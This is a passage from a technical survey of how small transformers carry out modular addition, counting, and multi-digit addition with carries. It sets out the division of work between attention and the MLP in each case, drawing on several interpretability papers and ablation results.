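where J is a matrix of ones and α is the attention rate. At α = 0 attention is constant, and at α = 1 it is ordinary. As α rose, the trained models changed from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range. In wider models the change came at a higher α. Their explanation is that a wider MLP can compute more, while each head still contributes only one attention weight for each pair of positions.

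However, ordinary attention doesn't always produce a Clock. After several tries at width 1,024, training with ordinary attention produced a model that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 99.5% on gradient symmetricity, which makes it a Pizza.

These results cover only models whose embeddings form circles. This was the case for 34% of the one-layer models that learned the task perfectly, and for between 6% and 12% of models with two to four layers. Others had embeddings along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those models' algorithms for future work.

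### The same neurons in different architectures

Work from 2025 challenges the idea that the two architectures learn different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained MLPs and both kinds of transformer with many different settings. In the first layer, almost every neuron's input before the ReLU had the form

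cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

They call this a simple neuron. Its weight to the logit of c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)). It is most active when a is near s and b is near t on the circle for frequency w, and it then raises the logits of answers near s + t on that circle. Its input contains no product of a and b, even in models with ordinary attention.

Nanda and colleagues described most neurons as second-degree functions of the operands, but they fitted the activations after the ReLU, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs before it. The ReLU itself creates second-degree terms, so both papers' descriptions can be true of the same neuron.

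Simple neurons can also produce both kinds of logit. Suppose one frequency has many neurons, with the values of s spread evenly around the circle. If s = t in every neuron, adding up their effects on the logits gives

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

times a constant, which is the Pizza formula. If s and t vary independently, the total is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula. A model can therefore have a Clock's logits without any multiplication in attention. Zhong and colleagues had already seen something similar in an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side. It had no attention, yet its distance irrelevance was generally very high.

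McCracken and colleagues compare the shared algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to candidates that lie close together on its circle, and combining several circles leaves one candidate. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that if each frequency contributes at most 1 to a logit, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the correct answer's logit more than 0.4 above every other. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' runs.

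In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the neurons of each frequency as a group. They prove that if s = t throughout, the neurons' inputs depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, and plotting them for all pairs fills a disc. If s and t are independent, the inputs keep a and b separate and form a torus, the surface of a ring. A true Clock would put all pairs with the same sum at a single point on a circle before the ReLU.

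They then trained 703 models of each of four architectures. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons had s close to t, which gives the disc. The MLP that received the embeddings side by side produced the torus. They also examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had released, one labelled a Pizza and the other a Clock. They show one frequency group for each model. In both groups, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the plot was a disc.

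Attention did a little of the multiplying in their models. In the transformers with ordinary attention, a few neurons had an extra term in w(a + b) before the ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that these models use attention as a weak nonlinearity. In deeper transformers, McCracken and colleagues found more such terms after the first layer, where an earlier MLP could have produced them.

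### What is left of the distinction

The MLP seems to do most of the multiplication in both a Clock and a Pizza, which counts against the idea that attention does it in a Clock. Nanda and colleagues' measurements support this, since the attention heads they studied supplied products at only two frequencies. The earlier finding that transformers with random fixed mixing learn modular addition is also consistent with it.

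But the two architectures still differ on average. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared them using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. For the operands that activate each neuron most, the distance was about 0.03 between the two transformers and at least 0.17 between either transformer and the MLP with side-by-side inputs. For average gradient symmetricity, the two transformers were 0.77 apart. The paper's table labels this difference "extremely strong", although its text describes the transformers as very close under all metrics. The values for individual models overlap, so neither metric can reliably identify the architecture from one model.

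The training settings may also matter. These models had 1,024 neurons in each MLP, twice as many as Zhong and colleagues' standard model, and a larger MLP might reduce what attention contributes. A larger MLP wouldn't explain the disc in the released Clock model, but that is only one model.

In the formula for a head's output, the second-degree part grows with sin²(w(a − b)/2), so it is largest for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| falls to zero for the same pairs. A small amount of multiplication in attention could therefore help with the pairs that an MLP handles worst. It would also make the right answer's logit depend less on the difference between the operands, so the model would look more like a Clock.

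"Clock" and "Pizza" are thus better used to describe patterns in the logits and gradients than to describe what each sublayer does. To find out which sublayer multiplies in a given model, an analyst can fix every head's attention weights at ½ on each operand and measure how strongly each frequency still appears in the logits. If a frequency remains strong, the model doesn't need attention to do the multiplication for that frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' model, frequencies 35 and 52 should weaken and the other three should change little.

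None of this explains why training produces sines and cosines. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) study that question, the second in a two-layer MLP without attention.

### When attention has to find the operands

In the models above, the operands are always in the same two positions, so attention does little more than bring them together. In the variable-assignment task described earlier, attention also has to look up the value of any variable in the sum, such as b in b + 19, before the MLP can add.

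In the two-layer model of Exoo and colleagues, the lookup relies on the variable names that the first layer copied. The second layer's QK circuit gives a high score when a name at the = token matches the name stored with a number. The vector that reaches the MLP is then almost parallel to OV(a) + OV(b), where a and b are the two numbers and OV is the second head's OV circuit.

The isolated path from this sum through the MLP to the logits reached 99.94% accuracy, getting all but two of the 3,481 pairs right. In this test the two numbers have fixed, equal weights, as with constant attention, so the MLP must do all of the multiplication. The neuron that Exoo and colleagues plot has the same two-cosine input as a simple neuron. The test gives each number a weight of 1, while real attention weights sum to 1. This difference doesn't matter because the model has no biases or normalization, so doubling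 the MLP's input just doubles its output.

The two parts also developed at different times. The path through the OV circuit and the MLP learned to add during roughly the first 5,000 training steps, while the model still couldn't reliably look up variables. Then, within about 100 steps, the = token began attending to the right positions and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. Until about step 14,500, the model still failed when the variable b was the second operand, an order missing from its training data. The adding circuit already worked, but the = token attended too weakly to b in the first attention layer, so the second attention layer didn't find b's value. Performance recovered once attention improved.

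By the end of training, the model scored 99.6% on unseen variable orders and 99.4% on unseen pairs of numbers. A new order mainly tests whether attention can find the operands, while a new pair of numbers tests whether the MLP can add them.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found much the same division in a different model. This model applies the same two layers repeatedly, with 16 heads per layer, and is trained on intermediate results as well as final ones. For sums of three variables modulo 23, the first attention layer copies the variables' names and the second fetches their values. The last MLP then adds the values. Sinusoidal functions of the total x + y + z become stronger relative to the rest of the signal as it passes through this MLP.

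### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

The same circuit can multiply if the embedding relabels the numbers. When the modulus is prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, which are called discrete logarithms. Modulo 7 with g = 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained Nanda and colleagues' architecture on multiplication modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding seemed to use every frequency about equally, as earlier studies had reported. After reordering the numbers by discrete logarithm, Nguyen found four main frequencies, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded mostly to a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. About 80% of runs from different random starts showed the same mechanism. For a composite modulus,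 some nonzero numbers have no discrete logarithm, and the model described earlier for modulus 165 sorts the numbers into classes instead.

Nguyen describes attention as routing the operands to the = token and the MLP as applying the trigonometric formulas. The evidence for the logarithms is strong, but it comes from the embedding and the neurons. The paper doesn't test the heads separately, so attention may do some of the multiplying here too.

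## Worked example: counting

Adding a start token to a counting model's input can change which sublayer does the counting. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) studies the histogram task, in which a model reads a sequence of symbols and reports at each position how often that position's symbol occurs. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

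"Counting in Small Transformers" describes two ways a one-layer transformer can count. In relation-based counting, attention compares the tokens and a single hidden neuron in the MLP extracts the count. In inventory-based counting, attention only averages the tokens, and the MLP uses one neuron per symbol to extract that symbol's count.

### Relation-based counting

Suppose there are T symbols whose embeddings are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The dot product of two symbols' embeddings is then 1 if the symbols are the same and 0 if they aren't. The start token's embedding is the sum of all the symbol embeddings, so its dot product with any symbol's embedding is 1, and its dot product with itself is T.

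In the simplest version, attention uses these dot products directly as weights, without softmax. A position that holds B copies every B with weight 1, the start token with weight 1, and nothing from the other symbols. Adding B's own embedding from the residual stream gives

e_B + count × e_B + e_start

The hidden neuron takes the dot product of this vector with e_start. Each e_B contributes 1 and the start token contributes T, for a total of T + count + 1. With the four symbols A to D, the sequence A B D D B B gives these values:

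| Symbol | Own embedding | Matching tokens | Start token | Total | Total minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

A bias of −(T + 1), here −5, leaves the count c. The output layer then has to turn c into a logit for each possible count k. The formula 2kc − k² works because it is linear in c and largest when k = c. For c = 3, the logits for k = 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8.

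The neuron is active at every position, so its ReLU has no effect. Attention performs all the nonlinear computation by comparing tokens, and an unembedding with biases could replace the MLP. This version also doesn't need the start token. Without it, a neuron that reads the sum of all symbol embeddings would receive count + 1.

### Inventory-based counting

If attention gives every position the same weight, it can't compare tokens. Its output is then the average of all the embeddings, which contains each symbol's share of the sequence. For A B D D B B, the shares are 1/6 for A, 3/6 for B and 2/6 for D, and every position receives the same three numbers.

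The MLP has to choose the share that belongs to the symbol at its own position. The residual stream makes this possible because it adds 1 to that symbol's coordinate. Write x_B for the coordinate along B's embedding and L for the sequence length. The neuron for B computes

L × ReLU(x_B − 1)

At a position that holds B, x_B is 1 + 3/6, so the neuron outputs 6 × 0.5 = 3. At a position that holds A or D, x_B is 3/6, so the neuron's input is −0.5 and its output is 0. No neuron is active at another symbol's position, because a symbol's share is never more than 1. All the neurons write to the same output direction, which therefore receives only the count of the symbol at that position.

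This is a gate like those in the section on token functions, and the position's own symbol opens it. The MLP now needs the ReLU, and it needs T neurons instead of one. Attention still has to gather the tokens, but it doesn't have to learn which ones to read. This fits the earlier finding that a model can learn the task with its attention frozen at random values.

### Why softmax needs a start token

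Softmax attention without a start token rules out the relation-based solution. Its weights always sum to one, so the neuron that reads the sum of all symbol embeddings receives 1 from the position's own embedding and 1 from attention, whatever the count. The matching tokens' share of the weight does grow with their number, but a neuron can only read that share for a specific symbol, so the model again needs one neuron per symbol.

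Making attention more selective doesn't help. If a B attends only to other Bs and itself, the average of three copies of e_B is the same vector as one copy, so the output doesn't depend on the count.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) gives a related argument for sequences of varying length. Writing a sequence twice doubles every count but leaves every average unchanged. A softmax transformer without position information therefore gives the same answer for A B D D B B as for that sequence written twice. This problem doesn't arise at a fixed length, because a symbol's share of the sequence determines its count.

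A start token occurs only once, so it can serve as a reference. In the construction above, its score is 1 for every symbol, the same as for a matching token, while other tokens score 0. If the symbol occurs k times, the start token's weight under softmax is

a = e / ((k + 1)e + (L − k))

where e is 2.718. More matching tokens mean more competition, so this weight falls as the count rises. The table shows the weights for A B D D B B, with and without a start token.

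| Symbol | Count | Weight on matching tokens, no start token | Weight on all tokens, no start token | Weight on start token when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.352 | 1 | 0.260 |
| D | 2 | 0.576 | 1 | 0.224 |
| B | 3 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.196 |

The neuron that reads along e_start now receives 2 + a(T − 1), which is 2.78 for A, 2.67 for D and 2.59 for B. This value depends on the count and not on the symbol, so one neuron is enough again. A start token in a counting model may therefore look like an attention sink even though its attention weight encodes the count.

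The steps between counts are uneven. With ten symbols in the sequence, the start token's weight falls by 0.020 between counts of 1 and 2, but by only 0.006 between 9 and 10. A model with a separate logit for each count can handle this because it only has to find the nearest of ten known values. Yehudai and colleagues instead want the count as a single number. In their construction, the last token attends to all its copies, and a position label lets the MLP read the weight that the token gives itself, which is about 1/k for a count of k. The MLP then converts 1/k back into k, using a hidden layer whose width grows with the sequence length.

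### Which solution trained models use

Behrens and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32, varying the embedding width and the number of hidden neurons. The two constructions imply which sizes should be enough for each kind of model. With at least 32 dimensions, the embeddings can all be perpendicular to one another, and relation-based counting then needs one hidden neuron while inventory-based counting needs 32.

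| Attention | Start token | Relation-based counting | Inventory-based counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights for every input | no | unavailable | 32 neurons |
| Dot products with softmax | no | unavailable | 32 neurons |
| Dot products with softmax | yes | 1 neuron | 32 neurons |
| Dot products without softmax | no | 1 neuron | 32 neurons |

*Counting in Small Transformers* (2025), the version of the paper published a year later, reports that the trained models closely matched the predicted regimes. If a model counts correctly with few hidden neurons, that is therefore good evidence that it uses relation-based counting, because the other solution needs a larger MLP.

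Behrens and colleagues tested for the strategies more directly by feeding the trained MLPs artificial mixtures of embeddings in place of attention's real output. In a relation-based model with a start token, the predicted count should change with the amount of start token in the mixture, whichever symbol is at the position. In an inventory-based model, it should change only with the amount of the position's own symbol. The researchers found evidence of both strategies in trained models.

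When the MLP has at least 32 neurons and attention can also compare tokens, both solutions are possible. Behrens and colleagues found it unclear which one their models used in this regime. Both solutions reach perfect accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to tell them apart.

Smithline and Mascioli studied the same task by training a linear probe to predict the count from the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. Their models had 128-dimensional embeddings, and the ordinary MLP had 512 hidden neurons. They also compared the ordinary MLP with a mixture of experts and with a gated linear unit (GLU), an MLP that multiplies the outputs of two linear maps. The table gives averages over five training runs.

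| MLP type | Probe accuracy after attention (%) | Gain from attention (points) | Gain from MLP (points) | Neurons selective for particular symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.5 | 57.2 | 24.4 | 33 |
| Mixture of experts | 90.3 | 72.2 | 9.2 | 50 |
| GLU | 28.2 | 10.1 | 71.7 | 93 |
| Mixture of experts with GLU | 36.6 | 17.8 | 62.9 | 96 |

Smithline and Mascioli label the first two types relation-style and the two GLU types inventory-style. GLUs may produce the inventory style because multiplication is a natural way to select one entry, by multiplying the share of the position's own symbol by 1 and all other shares by 0. But the labels are a matter of degree. In the ordinary version, a third of the neurons were selective for particular symbols, and the MLP still added 24 points.

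These relation-style models used softmax without a start token. The argument above seems to rule this out, but it applies only to models with one head and no position information, and these had four heads and learned position vectors. One position could perhaps serve as the reference instead of a start token. The label "relation-style" is also based on where a probe can read the count, which doesn't prove that attention compares tokens.

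Without the MLP's output, accuracy is near chance for all four types, even the one whose count a probe could decode 90% of the time after attention. The probe is trained separately to decode the residual stream, while the model's unembedding was trained with the MLP's output included.

The ablated models differ in ways that show up only when accuracy is broken down by true count. If a model's answers did not depend on the true count, its accuracies for the different counts would sum to at most 100%, because it would give the same mix of answers for every count. For counts 1 to 9, the published accuracies sum to 117% for the ordinary MLP and 124% for the mixture of experts, but only 101% for each GLU type, which is within rounding of 100%. So the ablated relation-style models still use a little information about the count, and the inventory-style ones apparently use none.

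### When the embeddings overlap

If there are more symbols than dimensions, the embeddings can't all be perpendicular, so each symbol adds a little to the apparent count of others. Suppose the embeddings of A and B have a dot product of 0.1. In a sequence with one B and nine As, the inventory's count of Bs is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which rounds to 2.

Counts are whole numbers, so small errors do no harm. With ten tokens, rounding always works if no two embeddings have a dot product larger than 1/18 in size, since nine interfering tokens then add less than one half. But a result called the Welch bound says that among T unit vectors in d dimensions, some pair must have a dot product of at least

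√((T − d) / (d(T − 1)))

in size. For 32 symbols this is 0.058 at d = 29 and 0.046 at d = 30, so the guarantee is impossible below 30 dimensions. Rounding saves only two dimensions in the worst case. Typical sequences are more forgiving, because errors from different symbols partly cancel.

Softmax with a start token tolerates far more overlap. Suppose A and B have a dot product of 0.5, and the model multiplies all scores by 10. The B and the start token each score 10, while each of nine As scores 5 and gets e^−5, or 0.7%, of their weight. The start token's weight is then

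1 / (2 + 9e^−5) = 0.485

This is close to 1/2, which indicates a count of 1, and far from 1/3, which indicates a count of 2. The inventory would have given 5.5. Behrens and colleagues likewise report that softmax and a start token make models more robust when the embeddings are small. In Yehudai and colleagues' construction, the width needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of symbols.

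Training doesn't always find such a solution. Yehudai and colleagues trained larger transformers, with embeddings of width 16, 32 or 64, on sequences of 50 to 200 tokens. As the vocabulary grew well beyond the embedding width, the error rose until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Wider embeddings, more layers and more heads all delayed the rise in error. The paper's abstract describes a strict drop in performance at the point where the vocabulary exceeds the width, but its account of the experiments describes a steady decline.

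Behrens and colleagues tested a narrow set of models, mostly with one layer, no positional embeddings and no causal mask. With a causal mask, the first B in A B D D B B couldn't attend to the two later ones, so the model couldn't give the full count of B's at that position. The probing results suggest that position vectors may provide references that these models lacked. The constructions also leave out LayerNorm, which can change the relative size of the MLP's inputs.

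### Counting occurrences without an MLP

The single neuron in relation-based counting is only a linear readout, so a model with no MLP should also be able to count. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with no MLP and no position information, in which a single attention head counts the spaces in a text. A boundary token at the end of the text attends to the text and also serves as the reference.

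If the boundary token has γ times the attention weight of any other token, a text with n spaces and m letters gives spaces a total weight of n / (n + m + γ). The readout multiplies this by γ, so the prediction is

γn / (n + m + γ)

γ = 200 is enough for texts of up to ten characters. Four spaces and six letters give 200 × 4 / 210 = 3.81, which rounds to 4, and ten spaces give 9.52, which rounds to 10. The boundary token receives at least 95% of the attention in all these cases. This head would look idle from its attention pattern alone, although the remaining 5% carries an exact count.

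A larger γ makes the steps between counts more even but also smaller, so the readout has to magnify them more. Shaffy and colleagues prove that γ must grow roughly with the square of the maximum length. Without normalization, the largest vector in the model must then grow in proportion to the length. LayerNorm after attention, with a learned scale, lowers this requirement. LayerNorm before attention, without a learned scale, bounds the attention scores and therefore caps how far the model can count.

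Giving each count a separate output, as in the histogram task, avoids the large weights, but the margin between the correct count's logit and the next highest shrinks as length increases. In trained models with LayerNorm after attention, the smallest margin fell from about 10^−3 at length 100 to 10^−6 at length 1,000, and training succeeded only after the researchers added a learned factor to enlarge the logits.

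### Counting distinct symbols with attention alone

Softmax's weakness becomes an advantage in a different counting task, *Count Unique Tokens*. This is the May 2026 puzzle in *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series in which the research group Bau Lab publishes small trained networks for others to reverse-engineer. The puzzle's transformer reads ten tokens from an alphabet of ten symbols and predicts how many distinct symbols occur. For a b d d b b a a a a, the answer is 3.

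The model has two attention layers with four heads each, no MLP, no LayerNorm and no positional embeddings. Its residual stream is 32 numbers wide. Of its 9,600 parameters, 8,192 are in the attention layers and the rest are in the embedding and unembedding. It gets every count from 1 to 10 right on held-out sequences.

Here the model has to ignore repeats, which softmax does well. Suppose a head scores b far above the start token, and the start token far above anything else. If b occurs, the head copies from b, and three occurrences produce the same output as one. If b is absent, the head copies from the start token. The difference between the two outputs can add 1 to a running total. In the earlier formula for logits, each symbol present adds 2k to the logit of count k, and a vector that is the same for every input supplies −k².

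Ten such heads in one layer would solve the task, but this model has only eight heads in two layers. A published solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, finds that the model divides the alphabet into four groups and uses one second-layer head for each.

| Symbols | Second-layer head | How the head detects them |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | Attends to b if present, otherwise to the start token |
| f | 1 | Attends to f if present, otherwise to g, d or h |
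| a, h, d, g | 2 | Reads a record of all four from one late position |
| c, e, i, j | 3 | Attends less to the start token as more of them occur |

The first two heads are simple detectors. In the first layer, b attends only to itself or the start token, and no other token attends to b, so its vector stays distinctive. The analysis attributes this pattern to b's very low key scores, which explain why other tokens don't attend to b. But b's attention to itself must also depend on its query. The symbol f behaves similarly, though it puts only 62% of its first-layer attention on itself.

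Each first-layer head attends to one of the four symbols a, h, d and g. Once that symbol has occurred, every later token other than b, f and the answer token attends to it with a weight of 1.000 and copies its vector. These positions therefore hold a record of which of the four symbols have appeared so far. Because of the causal mask, the last position that isn't b or f holds the complete record, and second-layer head 2 attends to that position. Forcing the head to attend there kept accuracy at 100%, while forcing it to attend to the first such position cut accuracy to 0.2%. This one head can add as much as 4 to the count because the first layer has already collected the information in one position.

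The same four first-layer heads also attend to i, j, c and e from the answer token, which comes last, again with one symbol per head. Each symbol found adds a vector to the answer position that points almost exactly opposite to the second-layer query that position would otherwise produce. This shrinks the query, and its score with the start token's key falls from 19.2 with none of the four symbols present to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 with one, two, three and four present.

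Second-layer head 3 uses this score. The start token's output favours low counts, so each drop in attention to it raises the predicted count by about 1. The first drop in the score is much larger than the others, but it may change the attention weight only slightly because the start token still has nearly all the attention. The weight on the start token also encodes a count in the histogram construction, but there it falls because matching tokens compete for attention, not because the first layer changes the query as it does here.

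The model therefore doesn't need an MLP. Softmax provides the nonlinearity needed to detect whether a symbol is present, and the residual stream adds up the results. The first layer's heads behave differently at ordinary positions and at the answer token, which lets four heads handle eight symbols.

The main causal test removed each second-layer head by mean ablation. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing the head's symbols and stayed at 100% on sequences without them. The prediction fell by about the number of distinct symbols in the sequence from that head's group. This is strong evidence for the four-way division, but the result depends on which inputs are averaged. In ten random symbols, b appears 65% of the time, so an average over random sequences would already contain about two thirds of b's contribution. The model would then tend to count b even when it was absent. The reported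 pattern fits an average over sequences without the group's symbols.

The analysis covers one trained model. Nothing in the task distinguishes b and f from the other eight symbols, so another training run would probably form different groups and might use different mechanisms.

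## Worked example: carrying and signs in multi-digit arithmetic

A model that adds numbers digit by digit has to combine the two digits in each column and pass carries from one column to the next. Researchers have reverse-engineered several small models that do this, and the models divide the work differently depending on their depth, attention mask and the order in which they write the answer.

### The subtasks

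Each column involves three subtasks: add the two digits and drop any ten, work out whether the column passes on a carry, and add the carry that arrives from the right. For 277 + 125 = 402:

| Column | Digits | Sum without the ten | Passes on a carry? | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 | 9 | only if one arrives | 0 |
| Hundreds | 2 + 1 | 3 | no | 4 |

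A column passes on a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, and never does if they sum to 8 or less. If they sum to 9, the column passes on a carry only if it receives one, so a run of such columns can pass a carry across the whole number, which is called a cascade.

Attention has to bring each pair of digits together, but a head with fixed attention weights can't detect the carry. Its output is a sum of one term per digit, as in the earlier gating example, so changing the first digit from 4 to 5 changes the output by the same amount whatever the second digit is. But that change should raise the carry from 0 to 1 when the second digit is 5 and leave it at 0 when the second digit is 4. The model must therefore detect the carry in an MLP or through attention weights that vary with the digits.

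### Two layers without a causal mask

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small models on three-digit sums such as 277 + 125 followed by three = tokens. These models have no causal mask and predict all three answer digits at once, one at each = token. Each layer has two attention heads and an MLP with 128 neurons. One-layer models didn't reach perfect accuracy, but all six two-layer models did.

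In the first layer, each digit attends to its partner in the other number. The head copies the partner, and the residual stream adds the copy to the digit already there. When Kruthoff removed the part of the stream that bypasses attention, accuracy fell to 13%. After the first layer, the main directions of variation separate sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more, and at some positions sums of 9 form their own group.

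In the second layer, one head matters more than the other. Kruthoff calls it the decision head because it brings in information about the column to the right. After this attention layer, the examples that need a carry are separated from those that don't, and the last MLP then adds the carry. The table gives the percentage of correct digits, averaged over the six models, after setting the output of the decision head or the last MLP to zero.

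| Sum | Answer digit | Carry arrives? | No decision head | No last MLP | No last MLP, off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | hundreds | no | 52 | 90 | 10 |
| No carries | tens | no | 31 | 95 | 5 |
| Carry from tens only | hundreds | yes | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| Carry from tens only | tens | no | 49 | 99 | 1 |
| Carry from units only | hundreds | no | 58 | 89 | 11 |
| Carry from units only | tens | yes | 100 | 10 | 90 |
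| Carry from units, tens sum to 9 | hundreds | yes | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| Carry from units, tens sum to 9 | tens | yes | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without the last MLP, the models still add digits well but usually leave out the carry. Without the decision head, they add every necessary carry, plus many extra ones. The models therefore seem to add a carry by default unless information from the decision head cancels it.

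Although the averages are near 50%, individual models must often have been almost always right or almost always wrong. Kruthoff reports a standard deviation of about 0.38 between models in these cases, whereas accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.29. The default may also depend on replacing the head's output with zero. Swapping in the head's output from a sum with a different carry would test the head's role more directly.

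### Finding the carry neurons

To find which neurons in the last MLP add the carry, Kruthoff used this procedure:

1. Sort the sums into five types according to where carries occur.
2. Compare each neuron's activation on the four types with a carry to its activation on sums without one.
3. Select every neuron that is more active on at least one of the four.
4. Set the selected neurons to zero and score the answers twice, once as they are and once with the missing 1 added by hand.

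In one two-layer model, this selected about 86 of the 128 neurons. Without them, the model was wrong on every digit that should have received a carry and right on all the others. Adding 1 to the wrong digits by hand corrected all the errors.

The selection rule is loose because a neuron has to pass only one of four comparisons, so a neuron unrelated to carrying would be selected at least half the time by chance. The rule also selected about 282 of 512 neurons in one larger model and about 650 of 1,024 in another, so the set grows with the MLP. The ablation is better evidence, since accuracy on digits without a carry stayed perfect with two thirds of the neurons switched off. Switching off 86 random neurons instead would show how much the selection matters.

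A second method uses only the weights. Kruthoff applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a matrix, to the weights that set the neurons' inputs. The leading direction sorted the neurons by their role in carrying. Neurons at one end were active mostly where a carry arrives.

Four-digit models and models with a causal mask gave similar results, with some exceptions. In three-layer models, no single head in the last two layers was decisive. In one two-layer model trained on less data, the first attention layer had already fetched the neighbouring column's sum. Kruthoff also added 100 six-digit sums to the three-digit training data, which raised accuracy on six-digit sums to 93%. The last MLP of that model no longer added the carry. Removing this MLP lowered accuracy on everything except carries into the first three answer digits.

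*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) offers some support for the division between layers. The four-layer model, trained to keep its attention sparse, added two-digit numbers by attending to the two digits in the first layer and, only when there was a carry, to the carry in the second. A model trained without the sparsity pressure got the same sums right with widely spread attention. Sparse training may therefore have created the division rather than revealed an existing one.

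### One layer, highest digit first

Language models usually write the highest digit of a sum first, before the digits of the lower columns that might carry into it. In 77778 + 22222 = 100000, the first digit is 1 only because the carry from the units column passes through four columns that each sum to 9.

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer, three-head causal model that adds five-digit numbers. As the model writes the answer, each head attends to the digit pairs from left to right, one column apart from the next head. To predict the thousands digit, the heads attend to the following columns.

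| Head | Column it reads | What the answer needs from it | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | thousands | sum without the ten | 10 |
| Second | hundreds | carry, 9 or neither | 3 |
| First | tens | carry or no carry | 2 |

Quirke and Barez propose that each head computes its result and the MLP looks up the answer for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, but they say they haven't proved this experimentally. The proposal may need to change because, by the argument above, a head can't detect a carry by itself if its weights on its two digits are steady. The MLP would then have to detect the carry as well as add it.

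Replacing the third head's output with its mean raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This confirms that the third head supplies the main digits. The test is little evidence about what the other two do, because sums without carries don't need the information they are supposed to supply.

Another of Quirke and Barez's ablations showed that the model uses nothing it computes before the = token. The architecture guarantees this result, since later positions in a one-layer model can read only the embeddings at earlier ones. Quirke and Barez suggest a different explanation, that a compact calculation may be easier to train.

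Their account predicts how the model fails. To determine the carry into each digit, the rule uses only the two columns to its right. Applied to 77778 + 22222, it gives 99000 for the last five digits instead of 00000, because the carry starts in the units column, which is too far from the thousands and ten-thousands columns. As predicted, the trained model had low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and high loss on longer cascades like 445 + 555.

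*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides five-digit addition into subtasks: making a carry, using it and passing it on. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), large language models tend to get a digit right only when the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry. They often fail even on 256 + 142, where the tens sum to 9 but the ones produce no carry.

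### How a second layer handles cascades

Quirke and colleagues first tried to fix the one-layer model by adding more heads and more examples of cascades, but neither change lowered the loss. The smallest model with a significantly lower loss had two layers with three heads each. Of their 46 models, 29 made fewer than 10 errors per million questions on each operation they had learned. The table shows how accuracy varied.

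| Trained on | Digits | Layers | Addition errors per million | Subtraction errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 1 | 12,621 | – |
| Addition | 5 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Addition | 13 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Addition | 14 | 2 | 199 | – |
| Subtraction | 6 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Subtraction, different random start | 6 | 2 | – | 3,889 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 3 | 2 | 295 |
| Both | 13 | 3 | 399 | 4,164 |

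From the accurate models, they worked out an algorithm that runs from left to right. Each column gets the status 1 if its digits sum to at least 10, 0 if they sum to at most 8, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. The units column can't receive a carry, so its status is 0 for a 9. Two statuses X and Y, with X on the left, combine as follows:

combine(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

For 77778 + 22222, the statuses are U, U, U, U and 1. They combine to 1, so the answer starts with 1.

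Every answer begins with a sign, so these models have one more position for computation before the first digit. Quirke and colleagues mapped what the first-layer heads compute at each position in a six-digit addition model.

| Token at the position | What the heads compute there |
|---|---|
| Tens digit of the second number | Status of the hundreds and tens columns |
| Units digit of the second number | Status of the thousands column |
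| = | Status of the tens and units columns |
| + before the answer | Status of the two highest columns |
| Each answer digit except the last | Digit sum for the next answer digit, and usually whether the column to its right carries |

The = token and the answer's + sign therefore both hold intermediate results. But activation patching showed that the carry used in the answer comes from the last positions of the question, not from the = position.

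The patching results also differ from the written algorithm in timing. The algorithm resolves every carry by the = token, but in the trained models the resolved carry appeared only where the model read it for an answer digit. The lag was two tokens in five- and six-digit models and three in an eight-digit model.

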